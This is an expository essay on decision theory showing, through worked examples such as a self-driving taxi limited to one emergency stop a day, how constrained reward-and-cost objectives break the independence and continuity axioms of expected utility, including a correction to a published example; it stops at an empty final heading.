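# How constrained objectives violate the independence axiom

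## What do the independence axiom and a constrained objective each say?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Under this theory, a coherent agent behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest average utility. A constrained objective is a different and very common way to set an agent a task. The agent must maximise one quantity, the expected reward, while keeping a second, the expected cost, at or below a limit. An agent that prefers everything within the limit to everything outside it can reverse its preference between two options when the same chance of a third option is mixed into both. The independence axiom, one of the four conditions behind expected utility theory, forbids that reversal.

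### Lotteries and the four axioms

Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. Getting an apple if a fair coin lands heads and chocolate if it lands tails is a lottery, and so is getting an apple for certain. A lottery can also have other lotteries as prizes. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the example of a half chance of x, a one-third chance of y and a one-sixth chance of a further lottery M. Multiplying the probabilities through reduces this to an ordinary lottery over final outcomes.

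The mixture pA + (1−p)C gives lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise. If A always gives an apple, C always gives chocolate, and p is 1/2, the mixture is the coin ticket.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions an agent's ranking of lotteries must meet for the agent to count as maximising expected utility. The modern version of their result has four axioms. An agent "weakly prefers" A to B if it prefers A or is indifferent between the two.

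1. Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, the agent weakly prefers A to B, or B to A, or both.
2. Transitivity: an agent that weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C.
3. Independence: the agent weakly prefers A to B if and only if it weakly prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

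Completeness is disputable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* questions whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Transitivity is easier to defend, since an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it with what it started with, minus the money. Continuity rules out rankings in which one quantity outweighs another at any odds. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, gives the example of a lexicographic ranking, which uses a second utility function only to break ties in the first. This ranking violates continuity but still satisfies independence.

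The theorem is that a ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers A to B if and only if the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The encyclopedia's holiday example shows how to assign utilities. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If you find Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has utility 3/4. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would instead put Bangkok at 4 but rank every lottery the same way, so only the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary.

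The equivalence also means that if a ranking breaks even one of the axioms, no utility function has an expectation that reproduces it.

### The case for independence

Von Neumann and Morgenstern left the independence axiom implicit. Jacob Marschak stated it explicitly in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud showed in 1952 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's original axioms already implied it.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) illustrate the independence axiom with two coins that have the same chance of heads. One pays an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh explain why by supposing that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, you get chocolate whichever coin you chose.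 If it shows heads, you get either an apple or a banana, so your preference between those two should determine which coin you choose.

The argument depends on getting the chocolate instead of the fruit, never both. HET Website's *The Early Debates* recounts that some early critics missed this and complained that the axiom ignored goods that go well together. Suppose one travel agency offers a ticket to Paris and another offers a ticket to London, and both introduce a 20% chance of getting London theatre vouchers instead of the ticket. The vouchers shouldn't draw customers to the London agency, even though they would go well with a trip to London, because whoever wins them gets no ticket.

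A harder case replaces the vouchers with a film set in Paris. A customer who has just missed a trip to Paris may resent their bad luck while watching it, and might pick the London agency to avoid that. A defender of the axiom can reply that "the film, after just missing Paris" is then a different outcome from "the film". The reply works, but it makes whether a choice violates the axiom depend on how finely one describes outcomes.

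The algebra is short. Write u(A) for the expected utility of lottery A. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so

u(pA + (1−p)C) − u(pB + (1−p)C) = p[u(A) − u(B)].

The terms in C cancel, and the difference keeps its sign because p is positive. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes independence as a cancellation law for comparing lotteries.

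Marschak's triangle shows independence geometrically. When there are three possible outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle, with the probability of the worst outcome on the horizontal axis and that of the best on the vertical axis. The remaining probability is that of the middle outcome. An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good, and independence requires these curves to be straight and parallel. They are straight because if A and B are equally good, mixing each of them with B leaves them equally good, so pA + (1−p)B is as good as B, and the whole segment between A and B lies on one curve. They are parallel because mixing A and B with a third lottery C at the same weight gives two lotteries that are still equally good, and the line joining them is shorter than the line from A to B but parallel to it.

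For the holidays above, the slope is 3. Moving one percentage point of probability from Bangkok to Amsterdam loses 0.75 of a point of utility. Each point moved from Bangkok to Cardiff gains 0.25, so it takes three to make up the loss. This ratio is the same everywhere in the triangle.

The best-known evidence that people break the axiom comes from choices Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the HET Website's version, most people prefer $100 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $500, an 89% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of nothing. But when offered an 11% chance of $100 or a 10% chance of $500, with nothing otherwise, most choose the chance of $500. Let A be $100 for certain, and let B be a 10/11 chance of $500 and otherwise nothing. Both questions compare A with B at a weight of 11%. The other 89% is a sure $100 in the first question and nothing in the second, so independence requires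 the same choice between A and B in both. The usual explanation is that people fear the disappointment of missing a near-certain prize. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* defends the pattern as rational, arguing that giving up a guaranteed sum changes the overall risk an agent carries. Neither account involves a constraint. An agent with a constrained objective considers only averages, so it has no special preference for certainty and breaks the axiom for a different reason.

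### Policies and constrained decision problems

The examples so far involve a single choice, but reinforcement learning involves long sequences of choices. It is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In the setting that Bowling and colleagues use, the agent alternately receives an observation and takes an action. The full record of observations and actions is a history. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far.

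Once the environment is fixed, each policy gives a lottery over histories. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities that the environment produces each observation and that the policy takes each action, given everything before it. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery, so the four axioms apply to an agent's ranking of policies. An agent can mix the lotteries of two policies by tossing a coin before its first step and following one policy on heads and the other on tails.

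Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over lotteries of histories, without mentioning any environment. These preferences cover lotteries that no policy in the agent's actual situation could produce, and the independence axiom applies to those lotteries too.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of such a problem. It has states, actions, a rule giving the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone, and a reward for each step. A constrained MDP has several reward functions, one to maximise and the rest to keep above set thresholds. Csaba Szepesvári's 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* lists the kinds of task that people find natural to specify in this way: limiting the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, or running a robot cheaply while it maintains a given rate of success. For a starting distribution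 μ, he writes the problem as

maximise V(r₀, μ) over all policies, subject to V(rᵢ, μ) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

Here V is the expected discounted total of a reward function, with later rewards counting for less, and the θs are the thresholds. Policies may use the whole history and may randomise. With one threshold, and with cost defined as the negative of the second reward, the problem is to maximise the expected reward u subject to the expected cost c being at most d. A lottery, like the policy that produces it, is called feasible if its expected cost is at most d and infeasible otherwise; these terms don't refer to physical possibility. For a lottery A, u(A) and c(A) are its expected reward and expected cost.

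The limit d applies to the average cost. If d is 1, a policy that has a cost of 0 in half of its runs and 2 in the other half is feasible, even though half of its runs exceed the limit.

Because both quantities are averages, both are linear in mixtures:

u(pA + (1−p)B) = p·u(A) + (1−p)·u(B)

c(pA + (1−p)B) = p·c(A) + (1−p)·c(B)

Suppose a self-driving taxi is limited to an average of one emergency stop a day. Under a cautious policy, it carries 40 passengers a day and makes 0.5 stops on average. Under a hasty policy, it carries 100 passengers and makes two stops. Tossing a fair coin each morning to choose the policy gives an average of 70 passengers and 1.25 stops, which is over the limit. The expected number of stops falls linearly as the probability of choosing the cautious policy rises, and it reaches one when that probability is two-thirds.

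Szepesvári makes the same point in terms of the MDP. Each policy has an occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, so each limit is a linear constraint on them.

In Marschak's triangle, with three histories of different cost at the corners, the lotteries with an expected cost of exactly d lie on a straight line. The feasible lotteries are those on the line or on one side of it. With more histories, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane. A mixture of two feasible lotteries is always feasible, and a mixture of two infeasible ones is always infeasible. A mixture of one of each may be feasible or infeasible, depending on the weights.

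### From a limit to a ranking

A constrained MDP is a problem to solve, whereas the independence axiom is a condition on preferences. To compare the two, one has to decide which preferences the problem expresses. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make a useful distinction here: they treat reward numbers as a notation, whose meaning lies in the preferences that the numbers stand for. For a constrained objective, the usual candidate is what may be called the constrained preference. It has two rules:

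1. If A is feasible and B is infeasible, the agent prefers A to B.
2. If both are feasible, the agent weakly prefers A to B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B).

The optimisation problem requires much less than this. To solve it, one only needs to find a feasible policy with the highest expected reward, not to rank the others. The second rule is a mild extension, since it compares the runners-up by expected reward as well. The first rule goes further, because it turns a restriction on what the agent may choose into a judgement about what is better. It ranks any feasible lottery above any infeasible one, however slightly the infeasible one exceeds the limit and however much more reward it offers.

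Bowling and colleagues take this step in a single sentence, and a decent argument supports it. Suppose the agent has only two options, A, which is feasible, and B, which is not. The constrained problem then has one solution, A. If the same objective and limit are to guide the agent whatever the options are, the agent must choose the feasible option in every such pair, and the first rule just records those choices. Someone can resist this argument by treating the limit as a feature of one particular problem, such as a budget that happens to apply this year.

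Neither rule ranks A and B when both are infeasible. A problem with no feasible option has no solution, so completeness fails until someone adds a rule for ranking infeasible options.

Ranking lotteries by expected reward alone satisfies all four axioms, and so does ranking them by expected cost alone. Combining the two with a limit can violate independence, because mixing a third lottery into two others can move one of them across the limit.

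### The reward hypothesis

The best-known example of this comes from a debate in reinforcement learning over the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. If that is right, a designer can in principle express any goal as one reward function. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out one consequence, that no goal can then contain values that can't be compared with one another. Bowling and colleagues set out to find all the conditions the hypothesis requires. They proved that a reward depending only on the agent's latest experience can represent a preference exactly when the preference satisfies the four axioms above and a fifth, about how delay affects value. The fifth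 axiom is needed only to keep the reward simple. With the first four alone, a suitable reward still exists, equal at each step to the change in the utility of the agent's history so far, but it may require a complete memory of the past. No reward can represent a goal that violates independence, even with complete memory, because any sum of rewards, averaged over histories, is an expected utility.

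Szepesvári argued in his post that constrained MDPs contradict the reward hypothesis if it means that a single reward function suffices for every problem. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) extend the challenge to living things, using the goal of gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. Their argument that no single reward can represent this goal relies on the violation of the independence axiom that Bowling and colleagues found in an environment with only two actions and four possible histories.

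## How does mixing in a third option reverse a constrained preference?

A limit on expected cost applies to the whole lottery, so if the agent will get some third option with a certain probability, that option's cost affects how much cost the limit allows the rest of the time. A low-cost third option can bring a choice that was over the limit within it, and a high-cost one can push a choice that was within the limit over it. Either change can reverse the agent's preference between two options.

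### Five options under one limit

The self-driving taxi is still limited to an average of one emergency stop a day, but it now has five possible ways to spend a day instead of two policies. We count its reward in tens of passengers and, to keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each option produces its reward and cost with certainty.

| Option | What the taxi does | Reward | Cost | Within the limit of 1? |
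|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Keeps to quiet streets | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Bold | Uses fast roads all day | 3 | 2 | No |
| Idle | Stays in the garage | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Edge | Uses fast roads outside rush hour | 3 | 1 | Yes, exactly |
| Breach | Drives fast roads without passengers | 0 | 2 | No |

The pair (3, 2) means an expected reward of 3 and an expected cost of 2. An agent choosing among all five options would take Edge, which has the highest reward of the feasible ones. Testing the independence axiom takes only two options and a third to mix in, so each example below uses three of the five.

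### Mixing in a feasible option

The agent prefers Safe to Bold. Bold carries three times as many passengers, but its two stops make it infeasible.

Now suppose the taxi's charger fails on half of all mornings, and the taxi then has to spend the day in the garage. The agent only decides how the taxi drives on the other days. Its choice is between these two mixtures:

½Safe + ½Idle = (0.5, 0)

½Bold + ½Idle = (1.5, 1)

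If the agent mixes the third option with Safe, the taxi averages 5 passengers a day and never makes an emergency stop. If it mixes the third option with Bold, the taxi averages 15 passengers and exactly one stop. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the agent compares them only by expected reward and prefers the one with Bold. Independence requires an agent that prefers Safe to Bold to also prefer the mixture with Safe.

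The preference reverses whenever the charger fails at least half the time. If p is the probability that the charger works, the mixture with Bold is (3p, 2p) and the mixture with Safe is (p, 0). The Bold mixture has three times the reward and is feasible as long as p is at most ½. Above ½, the agent abruptly goes back to preferring Safe. The Bold mixture improves as p rises to ½, where it beats even a full day of Safe. At p = 0.51, its expected cost is 1.02, and the agent ranks it below leaving the taxi in the garage every day.

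No single score of the form u − λc, where λ is the penalty per unit of cost, can reproduce both choices. Safe scores 1 and Bold scores 3 − 2λ, so Safe scores higher only if λ is greater than 1. The Safe mixture scores 0.5 and the Bold mixture scores 1.5 − λ, so the Bold mixture scores higher only if λ is less than 1. A more elaborate utility function would fail too, because the two choices together violate independence.

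### Mixing in an infeasible option

Edge and Safe are both feasible, so the agent prefers Edge for its higher reward. Suppose that on half of all days the taxi's owner takes it out for test drives, which carry no passengers and involve two emergency stops each. On those days the agent gets Breach, whatever it planned. The choice is now between:

½Edge + ½Breach = (1.5, 1.5)

½Safe + ½Breach = (0.5, 1)

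The test drives alone produce an average of one stop a day, which uses up the whole limit. Safe adds no stops, so the second mixture is just feasible. Edge adds half a stop on average, so the first mixture is infeasible. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with Safe, although it carries a third as many passengers.

Here even a very small chance of the third option reverses the preference. If the owner takes the taxi with probability s, the expected cost is 1 + s with Edge and 2s with Safe. Any s above zero puts the Edge mixture over the limit, while the Safe mixture stays within it until s passes ½. The preference is therefore reversed whenever 0 < s ≤ ½. Above ½, both mixtures are infeasible, and the two rules of the constrained preference don't rank them.

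Any s above 0 makes the Edge mixture infeasible because Edge's cost is exactly at the limit. If Edge had a cost of 0.5 instead, the mixture would have an expected cost of 0.5 + 1.5s and would stay feasible until s passed ⅓. The preference would then reverse only when s was between ⅓ and ½.

Each reversal involves one comparison between a feasible and an infeasible lottery and another between two feasible lotteries. The reversals therefore don't depend on the constrained preference leaving infeasible lotteries unranked against each other.

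### The third option changes the effective limit

When A and B are each mixed with the same probability of a third lottery C, C's contribution cancels from the differences between the mixtures in expected reward and expected cost. But feasibility depends on each mixture's total expected cost, which includes C's contribution.

The mixture pA + (1−p)C is feasible when

p·c(A) + (1−p)·c(C) ≤ d.

Solving for c(A) gives

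c(A) ≤ d + ((1−p)/p)·(d − c(C)).

The right-hand side is an effective limit on A, and the same limit applies to B because C and p are the same for both. Mixing also multiplies the reward gap between A and B by p, which doesn't change the gap's sign. So the agent chooses between pA + (1−p)C and pB + (1−p)C under the limit d as it would choose between A and B under the effective limit.

The effective limit is higher than d if C's expected cost is below d, and lower than d if C's expected cost is above d. For the taxi, with d = 1, the effective limits are as follows.

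| Probability of the third option | Effective limit with Idle | Effective limit with Breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | −2 |

Bold has a cost of 2, so it becomes allowed once Idle has a probability of 50%. Edge has a cost of 1, and any chance of Breach rules it out. Safe has a cost of 0 and remains allowed until the probability of Breach passes 50%. After that, the effective limit is negative, and since none of the five options has a negative cost, the agent cannot bring the average cost back within the limit.

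Mixing in a third option whose expected cost is exactly d, such as Edge, does not change whether an option meets the cost limit. An equal mixture of Edge and Safe gives (2, 0.5), and an equal mixture of Edge and Bold gives (3, 1.5). The mixture with Bold is infeasible, as Bold was, so the agent still prefers the mixture with Safe.

The table also shows why the reversals can seem sensible to the taxi owner. An owner who is allowed an average of one stop a day, and who knows the taxi will be in the garage half the time, can allow an average of two stops on the days it drives. The owner still cares about the same two quantities, but whether they prefer Safe or Bold for a driving day now depends on what happens on the days the taxi doesn't drive, and independence rules out this dependence.

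### Continuity fails as well

The agent prefers Edge to Safe and Safe to Breach. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of Edge and Breach to be exactly as good as Safe. With a probability q of Edge, the mixture is

qEdge + (1−q)Breach = (3q, 2 − q).

The mixture's expected cost is above 1 whenever q is less than 1, so every mixture that includes any Breach is infeasible and worse than Safe. When q equals 1, the mixture is just Edge, which is better than Safe. No value of q makes the mixture exactly as good as Safe. Even a one-in-a-million chance of Breach makes the mixture worse than Safe, although it lowers the expected reward by only three millionths.

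An agent that cared only about reward would break even at q = ⅓, where the expected reward is 1, the same as for Safe. The constrained agent can't use that point, because the expected cost there is 5/3.

Giving Edge some room below the limit doesn't restore continuity. If Edge had a cost of 0.5, the mixture would remain feasible up to a Breach probability of ⅓, where its expected reward would be 2, still above Safe's 1. Any higher probability would make the mixture infeasible and rank it below Safe, so there would be no probability at which the two ranked equally.

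*Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes a failure of continuity with the same form. It adds an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. If one safe lottery is better than another, mixing any chance of the terrible outcome into the better one makes it worse than the other, so again there is no break-even point.

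The resemblance is limited because Breach isn't infinitely bad for the constrained agent. The agent prefers an equal mixture of Safe and Breach, (0.5, 1), to the certainty of Idle, (0, 0), so it accepts a 50% chance of Breach for a small gain in expected reward. Safety First rules out that trade because it ranks lotteries lexicographically, first by the probability of avoiding the terrible outcome and then by other rewards. Adding the same chance of disaster to two safe lotteries leaves them tied on safety, so the better one still ranks higher. Like other lexicographic rankings, this one violates only continuity, while the constrained preference also violates independence.

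### The reversals in Marschak's triangle

In Marschak's triangle, the best outcome, Safe, is at the top, the worst, Bold, is at the far right, and Idle is at the right-angled corner. Only Bold has any cost, so the limit is a vertical line where the probability of Bold is one-half. Lotteries on the line or to its left are feasible.

Within the feasible region, the indifference curves are still straight and parallel, but they slope downwards, whereas those in the holiday example slope upwards. One percentage point of Bold adds as much expected reward as three points of Safe, so each step to the right has to be balanced by a drop three times as large. To the left of the limit, the constrained agent prefers lotteries with more Bold, even though it ranks Bold last among the outcomes. It ranks every lottery to the right of the limit below every lottery to the left.

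Mixing equally with Idle moves each point halfway towards the right-angled corner. Safe ends up halfway down the vertical axis, and Bold moves from the far right to the middle of the horizontal axis, exactly on the limit. The line between the two points is now half as long but parallel to the original, so an expected utility maximiser would keep the same preference. Here, however, mixing has moved Bold from the infeasible region to the feasible one.

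For the other reversal, put Edge at the top corner of the triangle, Breach at the far right and Safe at the right angle. The limit is a sloping line from the top corner to the middle of the horizontal axis, and lotteries on or below it are feasible. Mixing equally with Breach moves each point halfway towards the far right. Safe moves along the horizontal axis to a point on the limit, so it remains feasible. Edge moves down the long side of the triangle and becomes infeasible, because that side touches the feasible region only at the top corner. Continuity fails along the same side, because any move from Edge towards Breach, however small, drops the lottery from above Safe to below it in the preference ranking.

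### When the starting state is the third option

In a sequential problem, the mixing may come from the environment, which sets where the agent starts. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay or move right; in the right state, it can only stay. The agent maximises a reward r₀ and must keep the expected value of a second reward r₁ at zero or above. Only rewards from the first step count.

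| First step | r₀ | r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the left state | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay in the right state | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent always starts in the left state. Moving right would give it a reward of 1 but an r₁ of −1, which is infeasible, so it has to stay.

Suppose instead that a fair coin flip determines the starting state. If the agent's policy is to stay when it starts on the left, its expected r₀ and r₁ are both ½. If its policy is to move right, its expected r₀ is 1 and r₁ is 0. Both policies are now feasible, and moving right has the higher reward.

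The third option is starting in the right state, where the agent has no decision to make and collects an r₁ of 1. If the chance of starting there is at least one-half, this reward offsets the −1 from moving right. The left state is unchanged, including the agent's actions there and their rewards. Szepesvári uses the example to show that the best policy in a constrained MDP can depend on the distribution of starting states, even among policies that look only at the current state. An ordinary MDP always has such a policy that is best from every starting state.

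Violating continuity doesn't explain this difference. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that lexicographic problems, which violate only continuity, also have a policy that is best from every starting state, given finitely many states and actions and suitable discounting.

### The example of Bowling and colleagues

Bowling and colleagues respond to Szepesvári's challenge by showing which axioms a constrained objective breaks. In their environment, the agent chooses L or R twice, which gives four histories. It maximises the expected total of a reward r₁ and must keep the expected total of a second reward r₂ at zero or above. The first three columns below give their figures. The last column restates r₂ as a cost, 1 − r₂, so the constraint becomes an expected cost of at most 1.

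| History | r₁ | r₂ | Cost (1 − r₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| LR | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| RL | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| RR | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Measured this way, RR has the same reward and cost as Idle, and LR has the same as Breach. LL and RL are like Bold with a reward of 1 instead of 3.

Their three lotteries are A = ½RL + ½RR, B = LL and C = RR. The agent can produce each of them with a simple policy. For A, it chooses R and then picks its second action with a fair coin. For B it chooses L twice, and for C it chooses R twice. The expected totals are:

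- A has r₁ = ½·1 + ½·0 = ½ and r₂ = ½·(−1) + ½·1 = 0, so it is feasible.
- B has r₁ = 1 and r₂ = −1, so it is infeasible.
- C has r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, so it is feasible.

The agent prefers A to B because A is feasible and B isn't. Mixing each equally with C gives:

- ½A + ½C = ¼RL + ¾RR, with r₁ = ¼ and r₂ = −¼ + ¾ = ½.
- ½B + ½C = ½LL + ½RR, with r₁ = ½ and r₂ = −½ + ½ = 0.

Both mixtures are feasible. The second has twice the reward of the first, so the agent prefers it, which reverses its preference between A and B. The agent produces the second mixture by tossing a coin to choose its first action and then repeating that action.

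The arithmetic is correct, and the example works like Safe, Bold and Idle. RR is well within the limit, so mixing it with LL can bring the mixture within the limit too. As with the taxi, the mixture becomes infeasible if LL's probability exceeds ½. Bowling and colleagues write both comparisons as weak preferences, which an agent that is indifferent throughout would also satisfy. The violation requires at least one preference to be strict, and the totals show that both are.

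### An error in the published continuity example

Bowling and colleagues then give an example against continuity, but this one doesn't work as printed. They keep A = ½RL + ½RR and C = RR but change B to ½LR + ½RR. They rank A above B and B above C because, they say, A and B are feasible and C is infeasible. They then argue that no mixture of B and C can be as good as A, since such a mixture is always infeasible.

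The table of rewards contradicts this. RR has an r₂ of +1, the only positive value in the table, so C is feasible. The independence example requires this, because it relies on RR to bring LL within the limit. B has an expected r₁ and r₂ of 0, so it is also feasible and has the same reward as C, and the agent is indifferent between them. Every mixture pB + (1−p)C is feasible too, because its expected r₂ is 1 − p, which is never negative.

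The example also swaps A and B. Continuity, as the paper states it, requires a mixture of A and C that is as good as B, but the example looks for a mixture of B and C that is as good as A. If A is better than both B and C, no such mixture exists for an expected utility maximiser either, because averaging two lower utilities can't produce a higher one. The printed lotteries satisfy the paper's version of the axiom, which allows p to be 0, because the mixture of A and C is then just C, and C is as good as B.

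The preprint by Bowling and colleagues has the same wording, so the error didn't come in when the paper was typeset.

The example works if we change C to LL, which really is infeasible, and compare B with mixtures of A and C. The agent prefers A, whose totals for r₁ and r₂ are (½, 0), to B, whose totals are (0, 0), and it prefers B to LL. The mixture pA + (1−p)LL has an expected r₂ of −(1−p), which is negative for every p below 1. Any chance of LL therefore makes the mixture infeasible and worse than B, while A alone is better than B, so no mixture is as good as B without being better. LR or RL would also work in place of LL.

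The repaired example has the same structure as Edge, Safe and Breach. Like Edge, A is exactly at the limit, so adding any chance of an infeasible history would exceed it. The claim therefore holds despite the error in the original example. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* cites this part of the paper for the statement that constrained MDPs violate both independence and continuity. The statement is true, but the continuity part needs the repaired example or the taxi example as support.

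## Which constraints break the axiom, and can a different ranking of infeasible options repair it?

Almost every limit on expected cost produces the reversal, whatever the size of the costs and rewards. Ranking the infeasible lotteries differently prevents it only when the limit equals the lowest possible expected cost. Some other common limits, such as a cap on variance, break the independence axiom in more ways than a limit on expected cost does.

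### A general proof

Suppose there are three lotteries:

- A is feasible.
- B is infeasible but has more expected reward than A.
- C is strictly inside the limit, so its expected cost is below d.

The agent prefers A to B because A is feasible and B isn't. Now mix each of them with C, giving A or B a probability of p. The mixture of A and C is feasible because both parts are. The mixture of B and C is feasible when p·c(B) + (1−p)·c(C) ≤ d, which rearranges to

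p ≤ (d − c(C)) / (c(B) − c(C)).

Call d − c(C) the slack of C and c(B) − d the excess of B. The right-hand side is then slack / (slack + excess), which is strictly between 0 and 1. For any positive p up to that value, both mixtures are feasible, and the one with B has p[u(B) − u(A)] more expected reward. The agent therefore prefers it, which violates independence.

For Bold and Idle, the slack and the excess are both 1, so the threshold is ½, as in the charger example. If Bold involved 100 emergency stops instead of two, its excess would be 99 and the threshold would fall to 1%. A larger excess narrows the range of probabilities that reverse the preference but never eliminates it.

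Independence also fails if B has exactly as much reward as A. The agent strictly prefers A to B, but the two mixtures are equally good, and the axiom doesn't allow a strict preference to turn into a tie.

The reversal with Edge, Safe and Breach meets the same conditions. The mixture of Safe and Breach is feasible and can serve as A. The mixture of Edge and Breach is infeasible and has more reward, so it can serve as B. Safe is strictly inside the limit and can serve as C. The proof also covers an agent with several expected-cost limits, as long as C is strictly inside all of them, because mixing a small enough share of B with C then keeps the mixture within every limit.

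### Why ranking the infeasible lotteries doesn't help

Neither the taxi's reversals nor the general proof depends on a comparison between two infeasible lotteries, so no rule for ranking such lotteries can remove the reversals. The obvious rules also create new violations of the axiom.

Bold, at (3, 2), and Breach, at (0, 2), are both infeasible. Mixing each equally with Idle gives (1.5, 1) and (0, 1), which are both feasible, and the agent prefers the mixture with Bold. This violates independence if the agent treats all infeasible lotteries as equally bad, because mixing turns a tie into a strict preference. It also violates independence if the agent treats them as incomparable, because mixing makes them comparable.

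Ranking infeasible lotteries by how far they exceed the limit seems more sensible. Suppose the taxi has a milder infeasible option, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1.5. This rule ranks the milder option above Bold. But equal mixtures with Idle give (0.5, 0.75) for the milder option and (1.5, 1) for Bold. Both mixtures are feasible, so the agent prefers the one with Bold because its reward is higher.

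Ranking infeasible lotteries by reward puts Bold above the milder option before any mixing, but the preference still reverses at a different probability. If Idle has a probability of 40%, the mixture with Bold is (1.8, 1.2), which is infeasible, and the mixture with the milder option is (0.6, 0.9), which is feasible and therefore preferred.

A repair therefore has to either rank some infeasible lotteries above some feasible ones, as a fixed penalty per unit of the constrained quantity would, or change how feasible lotteries compare with each other.

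### When reward never favours exceeding the limit

The proof doesn't apply if every infeasible lottery has less reward than every feasible one. It may seem that a designer could easily meet this condition by giving bad outcomes a low reward.

Suppose the taxi's only costly outcome is Wreck, which has a reward of −1 and a cost of 2. Safe and Idle both have more reward than Wreck, and both are feasible. But consider two lotteries that include Wreck:

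½Idle + ½Wreck = (−0.5, 1)

0.4Safe + 0.6Wreck = (−0.2, 1.2)

Only the first is feasible, but the second has more reward. Mixing each equally with Idle gives (−0.25, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.6), and the agent's preference reverses. Giving the bad outcome a low reward isn't enough, because the agent can also gain or lose reward in ways unrelated to cost.

The condition holds for all lotteries only if reward is a straight-line function of cost. To see why, take any C strictly inside the limit and any infeasible B, and shift probability gradually from C to B. The expected cost rises until it reaches the limit at some mixture E. E is feasible, but mixtures just past it are infeasible, and their rewards can be arbitrarily close to E's. If some feasible lottery had less reward than E, one of these infeasible mixtures would beat it. So E's reward, m, must be the lowest of any feasible lottery.

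This is true whichever B and C one starts with. Reward and cost both change at a steady rate along the way, so reward falls by the same amount, k, for each unit of cost before and after E. Replacing only B or only C can't change k, so k is the same for every pair. The reward of every lottery is therefore

u = m + k(d − c),

where k is positive. Maximising reward then just means minimising cost, and the limit makes no difference. If the agent also ranks infeasible lotteries by reward, it satisfies all four axioms, but only because it has an ordinary utility function and a redundant limit.

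The same argument shows that continuity fails whenever B has strictly more reward than A. If every lottery at the limit had the lowest feasible reward, reward would be constant or would fall steadily as cost rises, and B could not have more reward than A. So some lottery at the limit, like Edge, must have more reward than some other feasible lottery, like Safe. Continuity then fails just as it did for the taxi.

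### Zero-tolerance constraints

The proof also requires a lottery strictly inside the limit. A zero-tolerance constraint has none, because it sets the limit at the lowest possible expected cost. For the taxi, this would be a limit of zero emergency stops. The expected cost can equal the minimum only if every possible history has the minimum cost, so the constraint limits each history as well as the average.

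Under a limit of zero, any chance of a stop puts the average above the limit, so mixing can't make an infeasible lottery feasible. Mixing an infeasible third lottery into each of two feasible ones makes both mixtures infeasible. Whether independence holds therefore depends on how the agent ranks infeasible lotteries. That ranking made no difference under a looser limit.

One ranking that works orders lotteries by expected cost, lowest first, and breaks ties by higher expected reward. All feasible lotteries have the minimum cost, so they come first and are ordered by reward, as in the constrained preference. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one multiplies their differences in cost and reward by p. This doesn't change which lottery has the lower cost or, if the costs are equal, which has the higher reward, so independence holds.

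Continuity still fails. With a limit of zero, the agent prefers Safe to Idle and Idle to Bold. Mixing Safe with any chance of Bold raises the expected cost above zero, so the agent ranks the mixture below Idle.

Other rankings of the infeasible lotteries break independence even here:

- If all infeasible lotteries tie, the agent prefers Safe to Idle but is indifferent once it mixes each equally with Breach.
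- If the agent ranks infeasible lotteries by reward alone, it prefers Safe to Bold, but equal mixtures with Breach give (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 2), and it prefers the mixture with Bold.

Zero tolerance doesn't determine which cost the agent should use to rank infeasible lotteries. The expected number of stops and the probability of at least one stop are zero for exactly the same policies. But a 1% chance of ten stops has a higher expected number of stops than a 5% chance of one stop, and a lower probability of any stop. Ranking by either measure, and then by reward, satisfies independence. The designer has to choose between them, and the choice matters whenever the agent can't avoid all risk of a stop.

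### Hausner's theorem

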